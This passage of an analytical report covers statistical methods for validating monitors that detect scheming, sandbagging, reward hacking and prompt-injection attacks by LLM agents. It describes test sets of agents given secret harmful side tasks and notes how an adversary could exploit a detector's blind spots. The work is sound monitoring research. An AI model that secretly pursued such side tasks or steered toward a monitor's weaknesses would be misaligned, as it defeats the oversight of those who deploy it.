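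*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses a test set made entirely with instructed agents. Scheming here means secretly pursuing a harmful goal while appearing to cooperate. The test set has 7,500 runs, divided equally among three models, in five environments that include a cloud-computing setup and a simulated office with email and banking. The agent had an ordinary task in every run, and in half of them it also had a secret side task, such as adding a hidden administrator account.

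A program checked at the end of each run whether the agent had completed the side task, so no language model had to label the runs. The best detectors chosen with each of two synthetic training sets had an average sensitivity (partial AUROC) of 85.3% and 86.6% over false-alarm rates from zero to 20%. A detector of rare behaviour would need a false-alarm rate far below 20%.

Storf and colleagues also used the check to decide which runs counted as events. They left out the roughly 49% of runs with a side task in which the agent didn't complete it, because they couldn't tell whether the agent had tried and failed or had ignored the instruction. About 7,350 runs with a side task therefore produced 3,750 events.

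Counting only successful attempts keeps the labels accurate, but the test then measures only how well the detector catches successes. Suppose a detector catches 86% of the successful attempts, and a third of the excluded runs were real attempts that failed. Its sensitivity to all attempts would be 89% if it caught every failed attempt and 65% if it caught none. Failed attempts may be easier to detect than successes if they were clumsy, or harder if the agent gave up early and left little evidence. METR instead labelled attempts as events whether or not they succeeded, partly because models may attempt sandbagging before they can do it well. This left some of its labels open to interpretation.

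The harmful and harmless runs in the test by Storf and colleagues also resemble the severe cases and healthy controls in the medical studies. The researchers chose clearly egregious side tasks to separate them from milder misbehaviour, and the harmless runs contained no secret instruction. An agent that partly exceeds its authority while trying to help would belong to neither group.

### Whether instructed deception is role-play

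A more basic objection is that a model told to deceive may not be deceiving anyone. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) is concerned with strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. An actor who says false things on stage isn't doing that, and a model told to play a deceitful character might not be either. A detector of deceptive intent would then have nothing to detect.

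Smith and colleagues give an example from MASK, a widely used test of honesty. The prompt casts the model as a secret service agent at a facility beneath the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it wrote its answer like a scene from a novel, describing its own posture and steady gaze. MASK would label the answer dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was talking to the President.

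Smith and colleagues then showed prompts from MASK to several Google models and asked whether the prompts were likely to appear in real use. All but one of the models judged most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked to guess the job of a prompt's author, Gemini 2.5 Pro often chose AI safety researcher. Smith and colleagues recognise that this evidence is only suggestive, because asking a model about realism may raise a suspicion it didn't have before.

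Training a model to misbehave may not produce real examples of deception. A model that learns to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice may have acquired a reflex, without intending to mislead her. Labelling runs by the model's written reasoning works better for current models, because a stated plan to deceive leaves little doubt about intent. But a test set built this way contains no deception that the model kept out of its reasoning, so a detector that only recognises stated plans would do very well on it.

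Whether an example is role-play matters less if the detector judges actions, as auto mode does. If an agent tries to delete a real database, the detector should block the command whether the agent is scheming, confused or role-playing. The problem is far more serious for an activation probe meant to detect an intention to deceive, because activations during role-play may differ from those during real deception.

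The usual reply is that seeding still exposes failures. If a detector catches only five of ten blatant planted events, we can be 95% confident that its sensitivity to events of that kind is below 78%, and it is unlikely to do better on subtler ones. Ten events can be enough to show that a detector needs more work, though they could never show that it is good. METR's detectors missed about a fifth of the sandbagging at a false-alarm rate of 5%, even though many of the examples were obvious. This is a reason not to rely on them to detect sandbagging, whatever the model's motives were.

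The reply is weaker for detectors of intent. Smith and colleagues point out that such a detector could in principle flag every case of strategic deception without flagging deception that is only reflexive. It might therefore be right not to flag a role-play. A team could count this as a failure only if it had some other reason to think that role-played and strategic deception look alike inside the model.

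Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can check whether detectors tested on role-play will work on real deception. They see some promise in natural misbehaviour such as reward hacking, because it gives a target that is harder to fake. However, its causes are often difficult to establish, and current models may not deceive strategically outside constructed tests. METR's 103 natural runs provide such a target and can show how well a detector recognises reward hacking. They can't show how well it recognises natural sandbagging, which METR looked for and didn't find.

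## What upsampling and synthetic examples add

A team with only a few events can easily make more. It can upsample the events it has by copying them, blending pairs of them, or asking a language model to vary them, or it can ask a model to write new ones from a description. Any of these methods can help train a detector, but they help much less with validation, which depends on how many independent events the test contains and how closely they resemble natural ones.

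### Four ways to make more events

Copying the events gives them more influence on training. With 20 events and 1,000 harmless examples, a detector can score well in training even if it misses every event. Making 50 copies of each event balances the two groups, and giving each event 50 times the weight has the same effect. In validation, copies only make the test set look larger.

Interpolation creates a new event between two existing ones. The standard method, SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique), dates from 2002. It treats each event as a list of numbers, picks an event xᵢ and one of its five nearest neighbours among the events, xⱼ, and places a new event at a random point on the line between them:

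x_new = xᵢ + λ(xⱼ − xᵢ), with λ between 0 and 1.

Interpolating between two examples works on the activations a probe reads but not on text, because two commands have no midpoint. Even with activations, the new point doesn't correspond to anything an agent did, so detecting it provides little evidence about a detector's sensitivity.

SMOTE is also less useful in training than its popularity suggests. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) compared it with no upsampling across many data sets and learning methods. SMOTE gave a better balance of sensitivity and false alarms in 83.5% of comparisons, but a better AUROC in only 49.7%, so it mostly moved the threshold. With two strong learning methods, adjusting the threshold directly gave a better balance than SMOTE.

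Hassanat, Tarawneh and Altarawneh (2026), in *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid*, explain why. If events make up a share π of the training data and synthetic events add a further weight w, the detector's log-odds shift by

ln((π + w)/π) + r(x).

The first term is the same for every example, so a team can get its effect by weighting the events or moving the threshold. The second term, r(x), varies between examples and disappears only if the synthetic events have exactly the same distribution as real ones. Otherwise it distorts the scores in a way that moving the threshold cannot correct.

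Using a language model to vary events is more promising for text. The model can reword a transcript or rename its files while keeping the dangerous action. Training on these variants makes a detector less likely to rely on accidental details. In validation, they test whether the detector still catches an event after changes that shouldn't matter. Someone has to check the labels again, though, because a small change to the user's request can turn an unauthorised action into an authorised one.

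Only examples generated from a description can cover kinds of events the team has never seen. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on 10 to 590 conversations written by language models and tested them on 6,462 separate conversations. On the main model tested, probes for high-stakes situations and for harmful replies came within a few hundredths of their best AUROC with 80 examples. A probe for whether a reply followed the user's instructions needed several times as many.

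The difference came mostly from variety. A reply can fail to follow instructions in several ways, such as refusing without a reason or contradicting a document the user supplied. Examples of one kind of failure helped the probe less with the others. For a single kind, 7 to 11 examples typically gave half of the possible improvement, regardless of the concept. When the description named the concept but not the kinds, the instruction probes averaged an AUROC of only 0.71 with 590 examples.

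In validation, a team can use generated events to measure a detector's sensitivity to each kind of event the team describes. It can't use them, or planted events, to learn how common each kind is or whether natural events are harder to catch.

### Why copies add no information

Suppose a detector catches 18 of 20 events, or 90%, and the team copies each event 50 times. The detector now catches 900 of 1,000. The planning formula gives a margin of

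1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000) = 1.9 percentage points.

With the original 20 events, the margin is 13 points. The detector gives the same result for every copy, so the other 980 results add no information. The correct interval is still the Wilson interval for 18 of 20, which runs from 70% to 97%.

### Upsampling before the split

Copies do more damage when a team makes them before dividing its data into training and test sets, because copies of the same event can then end up in both. Machine-learning researchers call this leakage. If the team copies 20 events 50 times each and then moves a random fifth of the examples into the test set, each event will have about 40 copies in training and 10 in the test set. A detector that has only memorised the 20 events will catch every copy in the test set.

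SMOTE can also leak information between the training and test sets, though less visibly. If it runs before the split, some synthetic training examples are interpolated from test events, and some synthetic test examples are interpolated from training events. Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, measured the effect on 10,000 points of random numbers, with a random 10% labelled as positive. Although there was nothing to learn, the AUROC was 0.95 when SMOTE was applied before the split, compared with 0.48 when it was applied after.

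The same mistake had produced a series of impressive medical results. Vandewiele and colleagues rebuilt 11 published studies that predicted premature birth from electrical recordings of the uterus, using a public data set with only 38 premature births. Seven of the studies had reported AUROCs, which ranged from 0.89 to 0.99. Vandewiele and colleagues came close to these figures only when they upsampled before splitting the data. When they split first, the same seven methods scored between 0.47 and 0.62.

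Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of applied papers using such methods make the mistake of upsampling the whole data set before splitting it (95% interval 26% to 48%), and they found no trend over time. Weighting events avoids the problem because it creates no new examples. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), an audit of a data set on customers who cancel their phone contracts, compared SMOTE with weighting, each applied before the split, and only SMOTE inflated the results.

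A team should therefore divide its original events first, keeping everything from one session on the same side of the split, and upsample only the training part. Variants written by a language model should also be based only on training events. If the prompt for generating training examples quotes a real event, that event can no longer go in the test set. Checkervarty searched the generated conversations for exact and near copies of the test conversations and found none, but such a search could miss a loose paraphrase.

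### The design effect

Variants of an event fall somewhere between copies and new events. Suppose a test has m variants of each original event, and ρ is the correlation between the detector's results on two variants of the same event. If the detector always catches all of an event's variants or none of them, ρ is 1. If knowing one result is no help in predicting another, ρ is 0. The variance of the measured sensitivity is larger than it would be for independent events by a factor called the design effect:

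design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of examples by the design effect gives the effective number of events. For 20 events with 50 variants each and a sensitivity of 90%, the results are:

| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective number of events | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | ±2 points |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 169 | ±5 points |
| 0.5 | 25.5 | 39 | ±9 points |
| 1 | 50 | 20 | ±13 points |

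More variants soon stop helping. As m grows, the effective number of examples approaches the number of original events divided by the correlation ρ. If ρ is 0.5, 20 events can never give an effective number above 40.

Even a weak correlation between examples from the same source matters when each source supplies many of them. Anglin simulated a classifier with a true rate of 90%, tested on about 30 texts from each of 5 to 50 people, with a correlation of about 0.11. The 95% confidence intervals that treated the texts as independent contained the true rate only about 65% of the time. For a fixed number of labelled examples, using more sources reduces the margin of error. With a correlation of 0.1, the margin for 400 texts is 4.3 points if they come from 40 people and 9.3 points if they come from eight.

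### 720 attempts or 72 scenarios

The Trajectory Labs test of Claude Code's auto mode consisted of 72 attack scenarios, each run ten times, and no attack succeeded. If the 720 attempts were independent, the upper limit on the success rate at 95% confidence would be

1 − 0.05^(1/720) = 0.42%.

With the 72 scenarios as the units, it is

1 − 0.05^(1/72) = 4.1%.

Both calculations are correct, but they support different claims. The first limit applies only to these 72 scenarios, which is enough for someone who wants to know whether the attacks would succeed if Trajectory Labs ran them again. Users will face other attacks, and the limit for those attacks depends on the number of scenarios. If the 72 are a fair sample of a larger set, we can be 95% confident that at most 4.1% of that set would succeed even once in ten attempts.

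A correlation of 0.5 between attempts at the same scenario would put the limit for new attacks at about 2.3%. But we can't estimate the correlation from this test, because every attempt had the same result. The limit also assumes a fair sample, which is generous. According to Anthropic, Trajectory Labs' attacks had been optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and attacks designed for the newer models might have done better.

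These limits describe the whole system, not the detector alone, because auto mode also scans what the agent reads for hidden instructions, and the agents rarely fell for the attacks even without it.

The same attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time, or 42 times in 720, against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the automatic review in its coding tool, Codex. The 95% interval would be 4.3% to 7.8% if the attempts were independent, and 2.9% to 11.2% with a correlation of 0.5. The 42 successes could have come from as few as five scenarios or as many as 42. Publishing the results for each scenario would show which interval is more accurate.

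### Resampling by source

A team with results for each source can calculate an interval without estimating ρ. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, tested how well eight language models found mistakes in 237 solutions to 79 physics questions. They used mistakes that models had made naturally, because planted mistakes might not resemble natural ones. They calculated intervals with a bootstrap that drew whole questions and kept all three solutions to each one.

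For a detector, the source of an example might be an original event, an attack scenario or a template that a program filled in with different details. If a team generated 1,000 events from 25 templates, it should resample the templates rather than the individual events.

When each source supplies many examples, both the sources and the examples within them may need to be resampled. In Anglin's simulations with 20 people and about 30 texts each, drawing people at random and keeping all their texts gave intervals that contained the true rate 91.7% of the time. Also drawing texts at random within each person raised this to 94.7%. Both methods added one made-up person with one success and one failure. The Trajectory Labs results would need a similar addition, since every attempt failed.

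### What a balanced test set distorts

Upsampling often produces test sets with as many events as harmless examples. Suppose a detector catches 900 of 1,000 events and wrongly flags 10 of 1,000 harmless examples. The next table compares that test with real use, where one action in 100,000 is dangerous:

| Measure | Balanced test | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 1% |
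| Share of alarms that are real | 98.9% | 0.09% |
| Share of unflagged actions that are harmless | 90.8% | 99.9999% |
| Accuracy (share of all answers that are correct) | 94.5% | 99.0% |

Changing the balance between the two kinds of example doesn't affect sensitivity or the false-alarm rate, but it does affect the other three measures, which combine results from both kinds. Precision, the share of alarms that are real, falls from nearly all to about one in 1,100. Accuracy rises, but it is useless for rare events because a detector that never raised an alarm would score 99.999%.

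To correct the mixed measures, a team can weight each example by how common its type is in real use compared with the test:

weight of an event = φ / (share of events in the test)

weight of a harmless example = (1 − φ) / (share of harmless examples in the test)

Here φ is the real prevalence. In the balanced test, each event gets a weight of 0.00002 and each harmless example a weight of almost 2. The 900 catches then count as 0.018 and the 10 false alarms as 20, so catches make up 0.09% of the weighted alarms, as shown in the table.

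The reweighted figure depends heavily on those 10 false alarms. The 95% interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 0.54% to 1.83%, which puts the share of alarms that are real between 0.05% and 0.17%, before allowing for uncertainty about prevalence. Adding synthetic events would not narrow that range. Reweighting also assumes that the events in the test resemble real ones. If they are synthetic and easier to catch, the 90% detection rate is too high for real events, and reweighting does not correct it.

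Intharah and colleagues found that 46 of the 110 applied papers they read in full reported results on rebalanced test data. Those results don't describe how the classifiers would perform on the natural mix of cases.

### A narrow interval around a different quantity

Auto mode's miss rate on the 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside had a 95% interval of 4.4% to 7.3%. Generating a million attempts would narrow the interval to a width of about a tenth of a percentage point, but would add nothing to what is known about the 17% miss rate on real overeager actions.

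Even the interval for synthetic attempts may be too narrow. Anthropic describes several types of attempt, such as putting passwords in web addresses, but doesn't say how many attempts were written independently. If the 1,000 had come from 50 templates with 20 variations each, and results within a template had a correlation of 0.3, they would provide about as much information as 149 independent attempts, and the interval would be 3.0% to 10.6%.

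### Combining real and synthetic events

Statisticians have ways to use both kinds of event without simply pooling them. One is to count each synthetic event as a fraction λ of a real one. In Bayesian statistics, this amounts to using the synthetic results as a discounted prior. *Learning a Size-Weight Frontier for Synthetic-Augmented Inference* (2026) gives the variance of the combined estimate, which for n real and k synthetic events is

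variance = (n × V + λ² × k × V_syn) / (n + λk)²,

where V and V_syn are the variances of a single real and a single synthetic result. Applying this to auto mode's miss rates, and taking nine misses among the 52 real actions, gives:

| Weight λ of a synthetic event | Estimated miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.3% | 7.0% to 27.6% |
| 0.01 | 15.4% | 6.8% to 24.1% |
| 0.05 | 11.6% | 6.3% to 16.9% |
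| 1 | 6.3% | 4.8% to 7.7% |

Even at a weight of 0.05, 1,000 synthetic attempts count as much as 50 real actions, and the interval excludes the 17.3% measured on the real ones. The formula accounts for chance variation and assumes both groups have the same true rate. If the rates differ, a larger λ gives a narrower interval around the wrong value.

A hierarchical model estimates how much to borrow. It treats each kind of event as having its own miss rate, drawn from a common distribution with standard deviation τ. If s is the standard error of the rate measured on real events, the model gives that rate a weight of

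τ²/(τ² + s²)

and gives the rest to the average of the other kinds. For the 52 real actions, s is about 5.2 points. If kinds typically differ by 5 points, and the synthetic rate of 5.7% serves as the average, the combined estimate is 11.2%. If they differ by 20 points, it is 16.6%. A team could estimate τ if it had results for many kinds of event. With one real set and one synthetic set, it has to guess. The model also assumes that real events are just another draw from the same distribution, which is doubtful if all the others are synthetic.

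*Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) makes a similar assumption about whole tasks, that the current task is interchangeable with others for which the method has data. It also suggests calculating one interval from real data and another from synthetic data, each at a stricter confidence level, and keeping only the overlap. For auto mode, ordinary 97.5% intervals would not overlap, because the real actions give 8.6% to 31.8% and the synthetic attempts give 4.3% to 7.6%. An empty overlap is at least a clear warning that the synthetic events are a poor substitute for real ones.

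Prediction-powered inference corrects the synthetic results using pairs. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) applies it to robots, running a small number of trials both in reality and in simulation, and many more in simulation alone. For a detector, each real event would need a synthetic twin:

sensitivity = share of real events caught + (share of all synthetic events caught − share of twins caught).

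Suppose a detector catches 40 of 50 real events (80%), 46 of their 50 synthetic twins (92%) and 950 of 1,000 other synthetic events (95%). The estimated detection rate is 80% + (95% − 92%), or 83%. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the method gives valid intervals even if the twins are poor predictors, because the real results correct the synthetic ones.

But synthetic events also add little if they poorly predict the results for real ones. With unlimited synthetic events and the best possible weighting, n real events give as precise an estimate as n/(1 − r²) real events would alone, where r is the correlation between the results for real events and their synthetic twins. For 50 real events, that is equivalent to about 60 if r is 0.4 and 139 if r is 0.8.

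The best weighting has to be estimated from the same few real events, which adds error. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that for normally distributed data, the method does worse than using the real events alone unless the correlation r is above 1/√(n − 2), or 0.24 for 20 events. In the paper's test on protein data with 20 real examples, the 95% intervals from the simplest version of the method contained the true value only 87% of the time, even though the correlation was 0.81.

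The method also requires the paired and unpaired examples to come from the same population. The robot researchers can ensure this by choosing at random which simulated environments to set up in reality, but nobody can choose which synthetic scenarios will occur naturally. In the example above, the extra three points are justified only if the 1,000 unpaired events have the same mix of kinds of event as the natural ones. If the unpaired events are easier to detect, 80% is the better estimate.

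### Checking synthetic events against real ones

All these methods assume something about how synthetic events relate to real ones, and testing that assumption requires real events that weren't used to generate the synthetic ones. The usual check on a SMOTE example is whether its nearest real neighbour is an event. That neighbour is often one of the two events SMOTE started from, so the example tends to pass automatically. Hassanat and colleagues applied this check to 91 upsampling methods on three medical data sets, and 30, 14 and 19 methods passed. When Hassanat and colleagues generated examples from half of the real data and checked them against the other half, none of the methods passed.

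However, the stricter check fails any example in a region where harmless cases outnumber events, so it doesn't measure realism. Genuine events failed it at about the same rate as the best synthetic ones. A validation set needs events from such regions, because those events are the hardest to tell from harmless behaviour. A more direct check is to compare the detector's sensitivity on synthetic events with its sensitivity on real events that the team has set aside.

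Suppose a team uses synthetic events to estimate a detector's sensitivity at 95%, and decides to reject that estimate if the detector misses six or more of 52 real events. If the true sensitivity to real events is also 95%, the team has a 4% chance of wrongly rejecting the estimate. If it is 85%, the team has an 81% chance of rejecting the estimate. If it is 90%, which means twice as many misses as the estimate implies, the chance is only 42%.

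## What claims a small number of events can support

A team may have only ten or fifty natural events to test on if it keeps them separate from its training data and synthetic examples. That is too few to measure sensitivity precisely, but enough to support some claims.

### From event count to strongest claim

The table below gives one-sided 95% confidence limits on the sensitivity of a detector that catches every event, except in the third column, where it misses one. The limits assume that the events are independent and similar to those the detector will encounter in use.

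| Events in the test | Sensitivity is at least | With one event missed | For each of five equally common kinds | A second detector is worse if it catches at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 34% | 5% | No result is enough |
| 10 | 74% | 61% | 22% | 4 of 10 |
| 20 | 86% | 78% | 47% | 14 of 20 |
| 50 | 94% | 91% | 74% | 44 of 50 |
| 100 | 97% | 95% | 86% | 94 of 100 |
| 300 | 99% | 98% | 95% | 294 of 300 |

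The last column applies when both detectors run on the same events, as in the comparison of auto mode with human testers. Only the events on which they disagree count. If the two were equally good, six disagreements would all favour the same detector only 3% of the time, and five would do so 6% of the time. To show a difference at the usual 5% level, the second detector therefore has to miss at least six events that the first catches.

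A detector that catches all five events in a test has been shown to find more than half of all events, but the test gives almost no evidence about how well it finds any one kind of event. Catching all ten in a test of ten doesn't support a claim of 75% sensitivity, and catching all 20 in a test of 20 doesn't support a claim of 90%. Five events can't rank two detectors, even if one catches all five and the other misses them all. With ten events, a detector that catches five might be just as good as one that catches all ten.

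Fifty catches support a claim of 90% sensitivity, even with one miss, but not 95%. If the events divide equally among five kinds, the detector could still miss a quarter of any one kind. A hundred catches support a claim of 95% overall, but not 99%. With 300, a team can claim 99% overall and 95% for each of five common kinds. But a kind that makes up 1% of events would appear only about three times, and three catches support a claim of only 37% sensitivity. No row in the table supports a claim that the miss rate is below one in 1,000.

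No row of the table shows that a detector is perfect, either. One miss would refute that claim if the event was labelled correctly, but catches are much weaker evidence because a nearly perfect detector produces them too. A detector with 99.9% sensitivity would catch all of 300 events 74% of the time. Catching all of 3,000 events would make 99.9% sensitivity look doubtful, but a detector with 99.99% sensitivity would still do it 74% of the time.

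### Expected missed events

Whether a miss rate is tolerable depends on how many events there are to miss:

expected missed events = cases × prevalence × miss rate.

Suppose a company's agents take 100 million actions a year. The next table gives the upper limit on missed events per year for a detector that caught everything in its test:

| Events in the test | Upper limit on miss rate | Prevalence 1 in 1,000,000 | Prevalence 1 in 100,000 | Prevalence 1 in 10,000 |
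|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 26 | 259 | 2,589 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6 | 58 | 582 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1 | 10 | 99 |

Because the formula multiplies the three figures, a tenfold error in prevalence causes a tenfold error in the answer. When the errors are independent, their squares add on a logarithmic scale. Take the miss rate on Anthropic's 52 real overeager actions, which is uncertain by a factor of about 1.8 in either direction, and suppose the prevalence is uncertain by a factor of 10. The number of missed events is then uncertain by a factor of

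exp(√((ln 10)² + (ln 1.8)²)) = 10.8.

Collecting four times as many test events would reduce this only to 10.2. At that point the team would learn more from a better estimate of prevalence.

A team that has already run its detector can estimate how many events it missed without knowing their prevalence. If the detector caught C natural events and its miss rate is m, it missed about C × m/(1 − m). With 90 confirmed catches and a miss rate of 17.3%, the estimate is 19 missed events. The interval for the miss rate, 9.4% to 29.7%, gives a range of 9 to 38. This method is a form of error seeding, and it fails in the same way if natural events are harder to catch than the test events.

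The expected harm is the expected number of missed events multiplied by their average damage. Missed events could do more or less damage than the ones the detector catches, so the average must cover only missed events. The harm in any one year can also differ from the expected harm. If a company expects one missed event a year, it has a 37% chance of a year with none and a 26% chance of a year with two or more.

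### How much of the answer a prior supplies

A confidence limit uses only the test results, whereas a Bayesian analysis uses them to update a prior. The most convenient prior here is a beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*). After *x* catches and *y* misses, it becomes Beta(*a* + *x*, *b* + *y*), as if the test had included another *a* catches and *b* misses.

Suppose a team has tested similar detectors and expects this one to catch about 90% of events. It holds this belief about as firmly as if it had already seen 18 catches and 2 misses, so its prior is Beta(18, 2). The detector then catches ten events out of ten. The updated average is

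(18 + 10)/(20 + 10) = 93.3%.

The combined estimate of about 93% gives two thirds of the weight to the prior's 90% and one third to the test's 100%. Before the test, the team was already 95% sure that the detector's sensitivity exceeded 77%, and the test raises that bound to 85%. The ten catches on their own support a bound of only 74%, so the team could have made a stronger claim from the prior alone, without running the test.

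A colleague with an equally firm prior centred on 50%, Beta(10, 10), would estimate 67% after the same ten catches. After 300 catches, the two estimates would be 99.4% and 96.9%, because a prior worth 20 events would then have only 6% of the weight. With ten events, disagreements about the result are mostly due to different priors. A team that uses a prior should publish it alongside the raw counts so that readers can substitute their own.

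People often avoid arguing over the prior by choosing a flat one, Beta(1, 1), which treats every sensitivity as equally plausible. After ten catches and no misses, it gives an average sensitivity of 92% and a lower limit of 76%, close to the ordinary confidence limit.

### Why testing alone cannot establish extreme reliability

Engineers faced this problem earlier with software for aircraft and nuclear reactors. The best-known requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argued that no feasible amount of testing could show that a complex program meets this requirement.

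They assumed that failures arrive at random at a constant but unknown rate. If an assessor with no prior opinion about the rate watches a program run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

After a thousand hours without failure, there is therefore a 50% chance of another thousand without failure. To have the same chance of a billion hours without failure, the assessor would first have to observe a billion, which takes about 114,000 years on one machine. A strong prior could make up for the missing evidence, but the conclusion would then rest almost entirely on the prior. In one of their examples, an assessor who can test for only 1,000 hours wants to show a median time to failure of a million hours, and has to more or less believe that figure before testing begins.

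With a flat prior on its detection rate, a detector that has caught n events in a row will catch all of the next m with probability (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 100 straight catches, the probability that it catches all of the next 101 is 50%.

Fixing each failure as it appears helps less and less. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system whose developers kept testing and repairing it. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Frequent faults show up first, so later repairs remove faults that rarely cause failures. A team that repairs its detector after every missed event should likewise expect each repair to help less.

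They also considered other evidence, such as a developer's good record, mathematical proofs, and backup versions of a program written by separate teams. Each adds some confidence, but in their view far too little to meet such extreme requirements. For example, the separate versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, much as two detectors tend to miss the same events.

Readers often took Littlewood and Strigini's earlier paper to mean that nobody could show a failure probability below one in 10,000 or one in 100,000. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they replied that they had set no such limit, and that what can be shown depends on the system and the evidence. By then, faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the limiting factor became doubt about the test equipment and the program that judges each result. Detector testing with synthetic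 events is in a similar position, because a team can generate a million of them and still not know whether they resemble natural ones.

How much the argument matters depends on the sensitivity a detector needs. Rare events are hard to collect, but a company can also accept a lower sensitivity when events are rare. If its agents attempt ten dangerous actions a year, a 1% miss rate means one missed event per decade, and 300 test events are enough to support that rate. If one missed event could be catastrophic, once a decade is too often, and the required sensitivity may be too high for any test to demonstrate.

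One solution is to require less reliability from the software. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, describe an example from Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. Its software protection system was originally required to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a backup. Later testing supported the weaker figure with high confidence. If a company similarly restricted what its AI agents can damage, it could use a less sensitive detector.

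### The reply from conservative Bayesian methods

Bishop and colleagues accept that the prior matters and try to build as few assumptions into it as possible. Their method is for systems that act only when needed, such as an emergency shutdown system. A detector fits this description, with each event as a demand and each miss as a failure.

The assessor states one belief, for instance 90% confidence that the miss rate is at most 5%. Many priors agree with that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the worst result. Before any testing, the worst prior puts the 90% at a miss rate of exactly 5% and the other 10% at a miss rate of 100%. The expected miss rate is then

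0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 100% = 14.5%.

A single catch rules out a miss rate of 100%, so the worst-case prior has to place the doubtful 10% of its probability on a lower miss rate. After ten catches, the worst-case expected miss rate is 5.4%, compared with 8.3% under a flat prior.

The ten events support a stronger claim here because the assessor began with a strong belief, and the events have removed most of the doubt about it. Further catches cannot bring the figure below 5%, because the worst prior gives no probability to lower values. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that most experts would find this too pessimistic. The figure can fall further if the assessor gives some probability to the system being perfect. That might be reasonable for a short program that blocks every change outside one folder, but it is hard to defend for a language model that has to judge what a user consented to.

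Being this cautious can also require many more tests. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate how many demands a program must handle without a failure before an assessor can be 99% sure that it will handle the next 46. With a flat prior, the program must handle 4,602. If the assessor commits to only a few features of that prior and assumes the worst about the rest, the number rises to between 39,000 and 47,000. After one failure, some of these partly specified priors cannot support the claim, however many successes follow.

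All the calculations so far assume that tests are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for doubt about this with a model in which one failure can make the next more likely. If a detector misses 20% of events independently, it has a 1% chance of catching 20 in a row. If it still misses 20% overall, but each miss is followed by another 90% of the time, that model gives a 49% chance, so 20 catches in a row would be only weak evidence against a 20% miss rate.

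*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when tests may be correlated and the prior evidence is weak, a longer run of successes can lower, rather than raise, an assessor's worst-case confidence. This is because the run could be due to correlation between the tests rather than the system's reliability.

Conservative methods therefore answer part of the 1993 argument. They let a team combine a few natural events with other evidence, and they show which belief the result depends on. Someone still has to justify that belief. For a detector, it would probably be based on planted events, which may not resemble natural ones.

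### What makes a count invalid

A result such as 20 catches out of 20 supports the limits in the first table only if a different result was possible. No other final result is possible if engineers keep changing the detector until it catches all 20 events.

Milder tuning, such as Anthropic's on its 52 real overeager actions, biases the measured miss rate less. Suppose a team tests three versions of a detector, each with a true miss rate of 20%, on 52 events. If their results are independent, the lowest of the three measured rates will average about 15%. The bias is smaller when the versions miss the same events, or when the team also uses other criteria to choose a version. Anthropic, for example, rejected the version with the lowest miss rate because it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

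Setting aside half of the 52 events for a final test would remove the bias but widen the margin of error from 10 points to 14. Testing on newly collected events instead avoids the wider margin, but the team has to wait for them.

Checking the data repeatedly causes a similar problem. A team can support a claim of 90% sensitivity with 29 events and no misses, 46 events and one miss, 61 and two, or 76 and three. A detector with exactly 90% sensitivity passes any one of these rules at most 5% of the time, but it passes 10% of the time if the team checks at all four points and stops at the first success. Dividing the 5% risk equally among the four checks solves this, but the first check then requires 42 events with no misses instead of 29.

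Any count also applies only to the versions of the detector and agent that produced it. A new agent may make different mistakes, so the old events may no longer be representative. When only the detector changes, the team can run the new version on its stored events. If auto mode caught 43 of the 52 actions and an updated version still caught all 43, the team could say with 95% confidence that the update lost at most 6.7% of the events the old version would have caught. This holds only if nobody used the 43 actions to design the update. Gao notes that the guarantee behind a false-alarm threshold has the same restriction and doesn't extend to a series of redeployments.

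After a miss, a team may want to repair the detector and restart the count from zero. Salako and Muhammad cite work by Littlewood and Wright showing that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair changed nothing. With the flat prior, one failure raises the requirement from 4,602 demands to 9,229. A repair can also make things worse, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that the possible damage has no upper limit.

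A count is most misleading when an agent, or an attacker directing it, deliberately chooses actions the detector misses. The 300 catches in the first table show that the detector misses at most 1% of ordinary events. An adversary who can find the kind of action it misses could use only that kind, which would raise the miss rate to 100%. Testing more ordinary events would not help, because they only measure how often people trigger the weakness by accident.

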